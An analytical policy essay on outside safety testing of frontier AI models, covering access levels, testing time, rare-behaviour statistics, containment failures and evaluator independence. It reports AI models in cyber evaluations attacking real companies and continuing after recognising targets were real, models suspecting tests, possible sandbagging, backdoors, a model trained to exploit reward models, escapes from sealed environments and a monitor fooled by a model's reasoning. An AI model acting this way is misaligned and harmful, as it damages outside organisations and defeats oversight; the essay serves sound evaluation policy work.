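Information about the model mostly helps testers decide where to look and whether to believe what they find. A list of the dangerous topics the developer removed from the training data shows them what to check. The company's own test results can reveal mistakes by either side. If a tester gets a model to complete an attack 20% of the time and the company's staff manage 60%, the tester has probably set up the test badly. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict its internal results. The assurance was useful, but METR could not verify it without the full results.

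Deeper access can make up for some lost testing time. Log-probabilities let testers reach a firm result with fewer attempts, and good documentation saves them from working out how the product fits together. But some flaws are still very hard to find from outside, however much documentation the developer provides. For example, a tester who can only send queries would have to guess the hidden trigger that makes a backdoored model misbehave.

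### Levels AL1 to AL3

Charnock and colleagues combine these kinds of access into three levels. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Queries, saved versions from training, reduced-safeguard versions, visible reasoning, filters on or off | Fine-tuning, control over how the model picks words, log-probabilities, the filters' responses | Reading and changing activations, fine-tuning with the tester's own training goal, direct access to the filters |
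| Information | Topics in the training data, instructions and tools given to the model, statements about internal tests, how well the filters work | Detailed internal test methods, settings and tool connections | Detailed contents of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts, rules for staff access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
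| Matching words in the EU code | "Best practice" | "The state of the art" | "More innovative" processes |
| When it is proportionate | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk | A significant jump in capability | A very large jump, a release that depends on the results, or when tools make white-box access safe |

Charnock and colleagues matched the access levels to the EU's code of practice based on their own interpretation of the code. The code describes its three standards for "appropriate" access in general terms, without listing what a tester should get under each. The researchers filled in those details partly from what companies were already known to provide. They acknowledge that people could read the code differently, and that even "state of the art" access does not necessarily satisfy it. A company that offers AL1 therefore can't assume it has complied, and a tester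 can't cite AL2 as an entitlement.

The labels are also not entirely consistent. Charnock and colleagues describe AL1 as leaving testers too little time to repeat their tests, but they give it the same 20 business days as AL2. They class observing activations as grey-box access, which is the label for AL2, but include it only in AL3. This is another reason for a law to list the permitted operations instead of relying on labels, and to set the testing time separately.

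Choosing a level by the size of the jump in capability is sensible but circular, since nobody can be sure how big the jump is before testing the model. A practical rule would start every new frontier model at AL2. An update could drop to AL1 if quick tests showed no important change, and testers could ask for part of AL3 to settle a specific doubt. For example, if a model did very well in chemistry but unexpectedly badly in virology, they might ask to examine its activations to see whether it was deliberately underperforming.

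Charnock and colleagues believe that AL2 is "clearly within reach" for frontier companies. The evidence supports this, since companies have already given outsiders fine-tuning access, log-probabilities and details of their filters, though not always together. AL3 was largely untried in January 2026, when the researchers knew of no outside evaluator who had tested a closed model with white-box access. OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with four outside organisations may provide some experience of AL3.

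### Whether deeper access changes the results

In 2024, Casper and colleagues argued that queries alone are not enough, citing the poor record of black-box methods at finding jailbreaks and backdoors. The best measurements come from *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used eight methods to try to remove dangerous biological knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta. This produced 65 versions of the model, and they then tried to bring the knowledge back.

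Five of their attacks used only prompts, as a black-box tester would. Six tampered with the model itself, for example by fine-tuning it or altering its activations. The researchers measured success with multiple-choice questions, where guessing would score about 25%. The original model scored 70%. The table shows results for three of the removal methods.

| Removal method | Score after removal | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
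|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Representation rerouting did best overall at removing the knowledge without damaging the model's other abilities. A tester limited to prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone, but one who could fine-tune the model would have recovered nearly all of it. The only method that resisted tampering well also impaired the model's ability to write fluently, so no company would want to sell that model.

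The fine-tuning took no more than 16 training steps and 128 examples, probably too few to teach a model that much biology from scratch. For six of the eight methods, a single step restored more than 25 percentage points.

Fine-tuning also did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 versions. UK AISI then tried its own prompt attack, which it had kept secret from the researchers defending the models. Fine-tuning matched or beat that attack on 60 versions and did worse on the other five. So a tester who fine-tunes a model will usually get a cautious estimate of what a clever prompt could achieve, but the exceptions are a good reason to keep using skilled human attackers even when testers have deep access.

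These results come from one small model, so the exact numbers may not hold for frontier models. The researchers also knew the model had once had the knowledge, whereas a real tester doesn't know whether there is anything to find. For a closed model that customers can't fine-tune, the 66% measures what the model contains, not what an ordinary user could get out of it. That knowledge would still matter if someone stole the weights or invented a better prompt.

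If a developer plans to publish the weights, testers must be able to fine-tune the model, whatever level of access the law otherwise requires, because anyone can do so after release. Che and colleagues note that Meta's reported safety testing of Llama 2 and Llama 3 did not include tampering. *TamperBench* (2026) collects tampering attacks in one toolkit, so testers no longer have to build them from scratch. It measures both a model's willingness to help with harm after tampering and its general ability, because a model that complies with dangerous requests but can't give useful answers poses little threat.

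There is less evidence from frontier models, and it consists mainly of individual cases, such as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested OpenAI would also detect something worse. If a later model behaved much better, METR would worry that it had only learned to avoid detection. METR says ordinary pre-release testing can't settle this, because testers would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

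According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), most outside evaluations have not included access to a developer's live internal systems. METR spent six days on site at OpenAI in 2026, but it was there to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, not to test a model before release.

### How long testers actually get

The EU code treats a testing window of at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and testing methods. Nearly all documented windows are shorter. Most of the entries below come from a list in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. The Substack writer miclchen compiled the list with an AI model and checked only some of the entries. Many companies don't publish their testing windows, so the ones listed may not be typical.

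| Model and release date | Tester | Documented window | Business days, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week | Under 5 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | Eight days | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | Three working days | 3 |
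| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week | 5 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, which tests for biological risks | 2 to 9 April | 6 |

Charnock and colleagues give the window for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as less than a week in one place and one week in another. Either way, the two testers had at most a quarter of the 20 business days in the code. GPT-5 came closest to that standard. METR received its first version on 10 July 2025, 20 business days before the release on 7 August, although it isn't clear that its access lasted until the release.

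Other testing windows from 2026 are harder to measure. OpenAI described the work before GPT-5.6 became generally available as its "most extensive evaluation period yet", but that phrase doesn't include a number of days that outsiders could compare. By contrast, ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* relays a Financial Times report that UK AISI had no access to Mythos 5.1 before its September launch.

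Apollo Research's work on Claude Opus 4.6 is the clearest example of how a short window can limit testing. Apollo received one version on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo saw no extreme misbehaviour, but it did not trust the model's good conduct because the outputs so often included statements that it was being tested. Better experiments would have taken a long time to develop, so Apollo gave no formal assessment and said that its testing should not count as evidence either way.

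Charnock and colleagues expect testers with one to three weeks to find mainly obvious problems, using tests they already have. With more time, testers can design new tests, fix the ones that break and repeat the ones with unclear results. This suggests a week may be enough to run a standard set of tests on a minor update, but not to examine a new model that behaves in unfamiliar ways. The 30 days in Executive Order 14409 would come to about 21 business days if a developer used them all.

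A long testing window needn't delay a release by the same amount, because outsiders can start on an early version. Anthropic gave its staff the first early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026 and announced the model in April. Outsiders could have tested that version for at least 26 business days without delaying the announcement.

Anthropic divided its own biological tests by how long they took. It ran the slower ones, expert attacks and trials with human volunteers, on an earlier version of the model without safeguards. It then used quick automated tests to check that this version was about as capable as the one it released. Outside testers could likewise run slow tests on an early version and a final check on the finished model.

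### How many runs it takes to find a rare behaviour

The number of days matters partly because some behaviours are rare. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.1 secretly sabotaged a piece of code in 0.8% of attempts. A tester who made 100 attempts would have had only a 55% chance of seeing it. While training Opus 4.6, Anthropic found that one group of internal signs that the model suspected it was being tested was genuinely present in about 1 in 1,000 transcripts. Suspicion isn't dangerous in itself, but a dangerous behaviour could be just as rare. A model that misbehaved at that rate would do so about 1,000 times a day if customers ran it a million times a day.

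If a behaviour has probability *p* of appearing in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For a behaviour that appears on average once in 1,000 runs, the chance is 63% with 1,000 runs and about 95% with 3,000.

If each run is a long software task that takes two hours, and the developer's rate limit allows ten runs at once, testers working around the clock can complete 120 runs a day. At that rate, 3,000 runs would take 25 days. If the testers also need two days to set up and one to analyse the results, a one-week window leaves four days for testing. A window of 20 business days (26 calendar days, from the first Monday to the last Friday) leaves 23.

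| Days of testing | Runs | Chance of seeing the behaviour | Chance of missing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 360 | 30% | 70% |
| 4 (one-week window) | 480 | 38% | 62% |
| 7 | 840 | 57% | 43% |
| 23 (20 business days) | 2,760 | 94% | 6% |
| 25 | 3,000 | 95% | 5% |

With a one-week window, the testers would probably miss the behaviour. If they saw no cases in 480 runs, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that it happens less than about once in 160 runs. In a product with a million daily runs, it could still happen more than 6,000 times a day.

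The rate limit matters as much as the number of days. If the developer allowed 63 runs at once instead of ten, the testers could finish 3,000 runs in the same four days. A law that guarantees 20 business days without specifying the rate limit therefore guarantees much less than it seems to. A better law would require enough capacity for a stated number of runs of a stated length, and let the developer choose between a longer window and a higher limit.

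The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that testers recognise the behaviour whenever it appears and that every run tests a situation where it can appear. If the software that reads the transcripts catches only four cases in five, testers need about 3,740 runs for the same 95% chance. If the behaviour appears in only one of four situations and testers divide 480 runs equally among them, only 120 runs can reveal it, and the chance of seeing it falls to 11%.

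More runs also won't help if the model misbehaves only when it is confident that nobody is watching. UK AISI gave this warning about its three days of testing Opus 4.6, which found no sabotage of safety research. For a model like that, testers need more realistic tests or access to its activations. The time for thousands of runs is better spent on behaviours that occur at random.

### Signs of nominal access

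A developer can follow the wording of an access rule and still give testers little to work with. One sign is that testers receive only an early version of the model, which is a problem if they never get to compare it with the final one. UK AISI did get to check this for Opus 4.6, and confirmed that its conclusions from an early version seemed to apply to the final model. A law could allow early versions for slow tests but guarantee access to the finished model for, say, the last five business days before release.

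Low rate limits are harder for the public to notice, because a report can truthfully state that testers had four weeks. Testers should therefore publish how many runs they planned and how many they completed. If they completed only 400 of a planned 3,000, readers will know that a clean result is weak evidence. It also helps to compare the testers' rate limit with the one the company's own safety staff work under. If the two differ, the company should have to explain why. There may be a good reason, such as a shortage of chips in the week before a launch.

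The developer may also change the model after testing. Brundage and colleagues warn that a system can change enough within days or weeks to make an accurate finding misleading. To check for this, testers could ask the version they tested and the version on sale the same 500 questions. If the model got about half of them right the first time, a change in its score of more than about six percentage points would be hard to explain by chance.

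That check would catch a large change in ability, but 500 questions are far too few to show whether a behaviour that used to appear once in 10,000 runs now appears once in 1,000. The developer should therefore have to tell testers about any further training, new tools or weakened safeguards added after the testing window closes. A stricter filter wouldn't normally require a new test, but further training would, at least for rare behaviours, because a few training steps can be enough to invalidate the testers' results.

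## Protecting secrets and containing the tests

Deeper access, weaker safeguards and thousands of runs make a test more informative, but they create more opportunities for accidents. Anything from a description of a training method to the model's weights can leak. The model can also act on the outside world during the test, for example by attacking a real company in what was meant to be a simulated hacking exercise.

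These dangers need different precautions. A guarded room makes the weights harder to steal, but it won't help if the test network has an open internet connection. A sealed network won't stop a tester from describing a training method to a rival.

### The Access–Risk Matrix

In May 2026, the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published a framework for managing the first danger, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026). It draws on 39 experts from AI companies, testing organisations, government and cybersecurity. The researchers held three online workshops from October to December 2025, and reviewers commented on drafts early the next year. Google, one of the companies that would have to grant access, helped pay for the project.

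The framework's centrepiece is the Access–Risk Matrix. Each row is a kind of access, such as querying the model, reading its internals or changing them. Each column is something that could go wrong. A "high" rating means that an attack would be much harder without that access, "medium" means that the access helps but isn't the main route, and "low" means that it contributes little. The row for querying a model looks like this:

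| What could go wrong | Rating | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Medium | Someone collects answers in bulk and trains an imitation on them |
| Learning how to build a similar model | Low | Someone maps the model's abilities by probing it |
| Tampering with the model | Not applicable | |
| Bypassing its safeguards | High | Someone exploits patterns in what it refuses |
| Use of the model for real harm | Medium | A jailbreak spreads to criminals |
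| Accidental exposure | Low | A tester unintentionally reveals a weakness |
| Stolen login | Medium | A tester shares a password carelessly |
| Access that outlasts the project | Medium | An account still works after the approved period |

Suppose a university team asks to query an unreleased model for four weeks. The developer can ignore tampering and focus on any jailbreaks the team finds, agreeing in advance who may see them and how the team will store them. It can address the last row by making the accounts expire automatically.

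The matrix is a useful checklist but a poor measure of danger. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative. They describe how much each kind of access helps an attacker, not how likely an attack is or how much damage it would do. Bypassing safeguards through queries and stealing weights through access to the internals are both rated "high", although a developer can fix a weak safeguard but can't recall stolen weights. Bypassing safeguards is also often the tester's job, so the risk is that the method leaks.

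Permission to change a model's internals gets the worst ratings overall. The danger is much smaller if testers work on a separate copy that the developer never releases and later deletes. The framework concentrates on what people might do with their access. It does not cover government testers, open models or misbehaviour by the model itself.

### Safeguards for secrets

The simplest way to protect the weights is to keep them on the developer's servers and let testers work through an interface. In 2023, Meta instead gave approved researchers copies of its LLaMA model, and the full model ended up on a public file-sharing network.

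Interfaces can still leak information. Charnock and colleagues note that testers may be able to work out a model's size and structure from its log-probabilities. Developers can watch for suspicious query patterns, but a tester looking for a rare behaviour may have good reason to send thousands of similar queries.

Some information is too sensitive to send to testers. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing it to a few members of an audit team at the developer's offices, under a strict confidentiality agreement. On-site rooms are good for reading documents and interviewing employees but less practical for tests that run around the clock for weeks. Testers can also restrict information within their own organizations. After an exercise to find weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents, METR (2026) gave the full report to Anthropic and a redacted version to only some of its own staff.

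Secure enclaves are protected areas of a computer that can process data without revealing it to the people running the machine. They could eventually let testers examine a model's internals without the developer revealing the weights or the testers revealing their methods. But Charnock and colleagues say such privacy tools probably need to become more efficient at large computations, and enclaves still require everyone involved to be online at once. For now, they look more suitable for narrow checks than for a full test of a frontier model.

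Logs record who connected, what they opened and what they ran. They discourage theft and help investigators afterwards, but people may read them too late to stop a theft. Detailed logs also show the developer the testers' questions, so the access agreement should forbid the developer from using them to train the model to pass the tests.

Staff vetting lowers the risk of a dishonest tester but can't remove it. Developers face the same problem with their own employees. US prosecutors, for example, have charged a former Google employee with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing centres. The principle of least privilege, which gives each person only the access a task requires, limits the damage that one person or one stolen password can cause.

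Two security incidents at METR show why protecting secrets matters. According to METR (2026), attackers stole a key to public models in March 2026 and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, someone tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers saw nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses. A stolen key to an unreleased model without safeguards would have been much more serious.

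Least privilege can also slow down a good test. If testers discover something alarming in the last week of testing, they may need deeper access, so the agreement should name someone who can approve it within a day.

### Models that reached real organisations

Irregular is an Israeli company that builds simulated networks for testing how well AI models can hack. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google disclosed hacking incidents in tests that Irregular oversaw. The internet connection was already open in these tests, whereas in the separate Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's models escaped from a sealed environment.

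Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the most detailed account. Anthropic began checking its records on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and stopped all cyber evaluations the same day. By 24 July it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July, although it could not immediately reach one of them. It published its account on 30 July.

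Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case in September because the first search had missed some transcripts. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

| Model | What it did | Whether it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems | It attacked after failing to abort its task |
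| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company in four runs and reached a database of customer or business records | No, although its reasoning recognised that the company was real |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Released harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems, then entered a security company's database | No; it kept describing its surroundings as a simulation |
| Internal research model | Broke into a company's application | Yes, once it concluded that the target was real |

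Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. By September it had concluded instead that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. When Anthropic reran parts of the Mythos 5 test with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Even the research model's decision to stop may have been chance, because it continued the attack in most reruns. Testers therefore can't count on a model to notice that the network is open and behave accordingly.

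#### Who was responsible

Irregular and Anthropic share the blame for the set-up. Irregular built the test environments and left them connected to the internet. Anthropic told the models in its instructions that they had no internet access, and it did not limit where they could search for the hidden information. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the companies and acknowledges that either could have caught the problem by checking the connection or reviewing the logs more thoroughly.

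Irregular explains in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that a fictional target in one test turned out to share its name with a real website, and that it typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete its evaluations. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure, according to Bloomberg. A short testing window therefore also makes it harder to ensure that the test itself is safe.

The incidents were also so rare that spot checks were very unlikely to find them. Anthropic's first search found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Someone who read 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts would have had only about a 4% chance of seeing one, and would have needed to read about 55,000 for a 95% chance. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample after the tests, which could not have stopped an attack in progress.

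#### Slow disclosure

*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular told all four developers about the incidents in late July. Anthropic went public that month, OpenAI and Meta in early August, and Google in September. In August, Irregular declined to say whether other clients had the same problem, according to *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026).

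Irregular says it timed its account to follow its customers' disclosures, and that the affected parties were notified. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* pointed out that the account omitted the total number of incidents. A testing firm has an obvious reason to let its customers speak first, but other testers need to know about a dangerous set-up quickly. Commercial pressure may not make firms disclose sooner. Irregular's co-founder Omer Nevo said in Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm* that the firm had lost no clients over the incidents.

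#### A different failure at UK AISI

The unauthorised actions that UK AISI reported on 4 August had a different cause. The institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access and turned off its cyber safeguards for a test, so checking for an accidental connection would not have prevented the actions. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that UK AISI found no resulting harm.

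### What the companies changed

Anthropic announced on 31 August that external cyber evaluations had resumed, 39 days after it stopped them. It had paused its internal evaluations only briefly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a new system that blocks attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its riskiest internal tests to more strongly isolated computers. It now requires outside organisations to commit to a set of precautions before they test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards.

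The new system reliably caught the harmful behaviour when Anthropic tested it on the earlier incidents. A different monitor, which reviewed the models' reasoning after the tests, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it classified the environment as simulated based on that reasoning. Monitors therefore need to check a model's network activity as well as its reasoning.

Irregular disabled the affected evaluation and reviewed its logs. It is expanding manual review and setting up a team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It plans to agree with its customers more clearly on the details of each test and to keep checking whether fictional names match real websites.

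The pause had a cost, since outsiders lost more than five weeks in which they could have tested Anthropic's unreleased models for cyber risks.

### Conditions to meet before access begins

Precautions against leaks should become stricter as access gets deeper. The columns below correspond roughly to levels AL1 to AL3, and each includes the conditions to its left.

| | Queries only | Fine-tuning and log-probabilities | Full access to internals |
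|---|---|---|---|
| People | Named users who have security training | Background checks | The smallest workable team, with stricter vetting |
| Logins | Two-step login and automatic expiry | Physical security keys | Separate approval for each kind of operation |
| Place of work | The tester's own computers, through an interface | A workspace on the developer's servers | A guarded room or a remote system that blocks copying |
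| Records | Logs of logins and queries | Logs of every change to the model | Recorded sessions, with review during the test |
| Test results | Encrypted storage and a deletion date | A list of people who may see each file | Checks for secrets before files leave the system |
| Proof of security | A written assessment of the tester's security | An independent assessment | A rehearsal with harmless data |

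Containment should depend on what the model can do during the test, because none of the breaches at Irregular required access to the weights. A tester who only sends queries may need very strict containment if the model has no cyber safeguards and can operate a computer. A researcher who studies the activations of a model with no tools may need much less. Before any test of hacking ability with reduced safeguards, the outside party should show that:

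1. The environment has no internet connection, and someone who did not build it has checked.
2. The model has tried to escape during a closely supervised rehearsal, and the testers have fixed any weakness it found.
3. Every task has a solution inside the environment, because models that can't solve a task may look elsewhere. No fictional target shares a name with a real organisation.
4. The instructions state which targets and actions are allowed. They should tell the model not to use the internet, instead of claiming that it has no access.
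5. A monitor watches the model's actions and network traffic, and can stop a run immediately.
6. The developer and tester have agreed in writing on the set-up, on who can halt the test, and on how quickly they will warn affected organisations and other users of the same environment.

Most of these conditions come from Anthropic's new requirements. The independent check and the duty to warn others go beyond those requirements and address the misunderstanding and slow disclosure in the Irregular case.

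Some tests may still need the internet. Irregular argues that real attackers use it, so a completely sealed test can miss part of the threat. Anthropic now considers such tests individually and looks at whether the testers can reliably detect and stop actions outside the agreed scope. This seems reasonable, as long as testers try a sealed version first and connect the model only if they can't answer their question that way.

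### Whether these risks justify limiting access

Developers have good reasons to worry about their secrets leaking. A hostile government might find a small testing organisation easier to break into than a large AI company. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended withholding details of what was speeding up the company's research because they were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" to go faster.

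But Anthropic had already given METR sensitive internal data for that research, including test scores for unreleased models, and let it interview staff. McCandlish was defending limits on publication, which are easier to justify than limits on what a trusted evaluator may see.

Charnock and colleagues argue that technical, legal and physical safeguards can probably manage the security risks of deeper access. Their argument is fairly convincing on protecting secrets, since many of these safeguards are routine in other industries. It is less complete on containing the tests, because they wrote in January 2026, before the breaches became public, and mainly discussed leaks and misuse by people. The Irregular incidents show that even a specialist firm trusted by several leading developers can get basic precautions wrong.

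Even so, Anthropic's decision to resume outside testing suggests that it considers the risk manageable under stricter conditions. A developer that refuses access on security grounds should therefore have to say which condition the tester hasn't met and give the tester a chance to meet it. If a university group can't afford a secure workspace, the developer could host one on its own servers, so that security requirements don't limit testing to a few wealthy organisations.

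## Choosing evaluators and fixing what they may publish

An outside organisation can meet every security condition and still lack the skill to find a well-hidden problem, or have a reason to play down what it finds. Even a skilled and honest evaluator is of little use to the public if the developer can rewrite its report. A rule on access therefore also has to specify who evaluates and what they may publish.

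### Competence

It makes sense to approve evaluators for particular dangers rather than for AI in general, because a team that is very good at breaking into networks may know almost nothing about biological viruses. Past work is the obvious evidence of competence, but relying on it would favour the few organisations that developers have already given access.

A practical exam would be fairer. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) describe something close to one in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit errors in the systems that score AI answers, then asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. An exam should therefore give candidates the access they would have in real work. An accrediting body would also need a new model for each round, because the answer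 would soon become known.

Evaluators need enough staff as well as skill. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, investigated the Hugging Face break-in. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, though they acknowledged that the agents had far worse judgement than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three researchers, said the agents' work was often wrong or missed key details. Evaluators should therefore report how much of the evidence a person read.

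### Independence

An evaluator can depend on a developer through shares, fees or the hope of being invited back. Shares are the easiest to deal with, because an agreement can forbid evaluators from owning any. The agreement should also make evaluators disclose job offers and takeover talks, since an evaluator that might sell itself to the developer has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four new assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down.

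People also move between these organisations. *Trust but Verify*, the guide to California's AI law, had 13 authors. One now works at Anthropic, and one of their advisers now works at OpenAI. These moves are not improper, but an evaluator who hopes to work for a company may assess it too leniently. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods.

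Some evaluators charge no fees. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, although companies supply access and tokens (the units of text that models process and customers pay for). Donations fund METR, which refuses them from employees of frontier AI companies. This is a good arrangement for one organisation, but donors are unlikely to pay for thorough testing of every developer every year.

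Pollution auditing provides good evidence that it matters who chooses and pays evaluators. Industrial plants in Gujarat, India, used to hire their own pollution auditors. In an experiment reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some plants, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the central fund. Pollution readings are also much easier to recheck than tests of an AI model.

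The hope of being invited back is the hardest problem, because it affects even evaluators who take no money. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes how METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their report on the Hugging Face break-in after feedback from OpenAI. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. But they also said that their worry about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents shaped their drafting and redaction decisions. They deserve credit for admitting this, and other evaluators probably feel the same pressure without saying so.

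METR's experience with Anthropic is more encouraging. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on AI that speeds up AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR deeper access than any other evaluator. But this is only one case, and METR is unusually hard to replace, so a less famous evaluator might not have fared as well.

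### Who should choose

| Who chooses | Advantage | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | It can act quickly and pick people who know its systems | It can pick a lenient evaluator and drop a harsh one |
| The developer, from a public register | Anyone can check an evaluator's record and conflicts of interest | It can still pick the most lenient name, and a register with low standards proves little |
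| A regulator | The developer can't shop around | The choice may be slow or political, and officials may be poor judges of skill |

Anthropic and OpenAI currently choose their own evaluators. California's AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol in a register and let people report misconduct. That could expose a dishonest auditor, but enrolling would not test an auditor's competence. The FRONTIER Act would be stricter because the Commerce Department would license verifiers, although companies would still hire their own.

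Government selection also needs published standards. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises Executive Order 14409 for giving "trusted partners" early access to powerful models without public criteria for who qualifies. These partners are not evaluators, but choosing evaluators without public criteria would be at least as harmful. Rejected applicants wouldn't know what to improve, and outsiders couldn't tell whether officials had favoured a friend.

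The Federation proposes that NIST publish criteria based on what each partner does. It also wants federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to act as outside assessors. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't rely on developers' money. But they would be much less independent of the government than of the companies, because the Defense Department would designate them and also includes the NSA, whose benchmarks they would assess.

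A good compromise is for a public body to approve evaluators for each danger against published criteria, then draw one by lot for each major model. Suppose the body has approved eight evaluators for biological risks, and two are excluded because they have a conflict of interest with the developer. A developer that would have picked the most lenient of the remaining six has only a one in six chance of getting it. The developer could still invite a second evaluator of its own choice, and so keep the benefits of a good working relationship.

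Even a well-chosen evaluator can work under bad conditions. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has published a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum conditions for access, independence and transparency in outside evaluations. The non-profit research lab Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. AEF-1 makes evaluations easier to compare, but evaluators wrote it, companies do not have to accept it, and good conditions do not prove that an evaluator is competent.

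### From the September pledges to contracts

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. He said they should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same day that his company would give evaluators "employee-like access", and OpenAI later added they should have "editorial independence".

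OpenAI published more detailed principles later that month. They included giving the company time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI also wanted both sides to agree on scope and access before testing begins. Both ideas are sensible, but a company could use the first to delay a report and the second to keep evaluators away from its weak points.

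Evaluators set out their own minimum conditions in a public letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. They asked for control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

The companies were less generous in private negotiations than in their pledges. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. Proposals included having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

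Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and decided what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted confidential information redacted but did not want approval over the full text. Reuters relied on unnamed sources for its account of the talks, but it also saw an existing contract that let a developer block the publication of confidential information. How much control this gives the developer depends on who decides what is confidential.

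#### Anthropic's three tiers

In its own proposal, published on 14 October, METR called for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. It said evaluators experimenting on unreleased models should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR the next day. As Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* explains, the company is developing three tiers:

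- Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.
- Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can redact their reports.
- The top tier adds access like an employee's. METR is the only member, with six staff who have Anthropic computers and office space.

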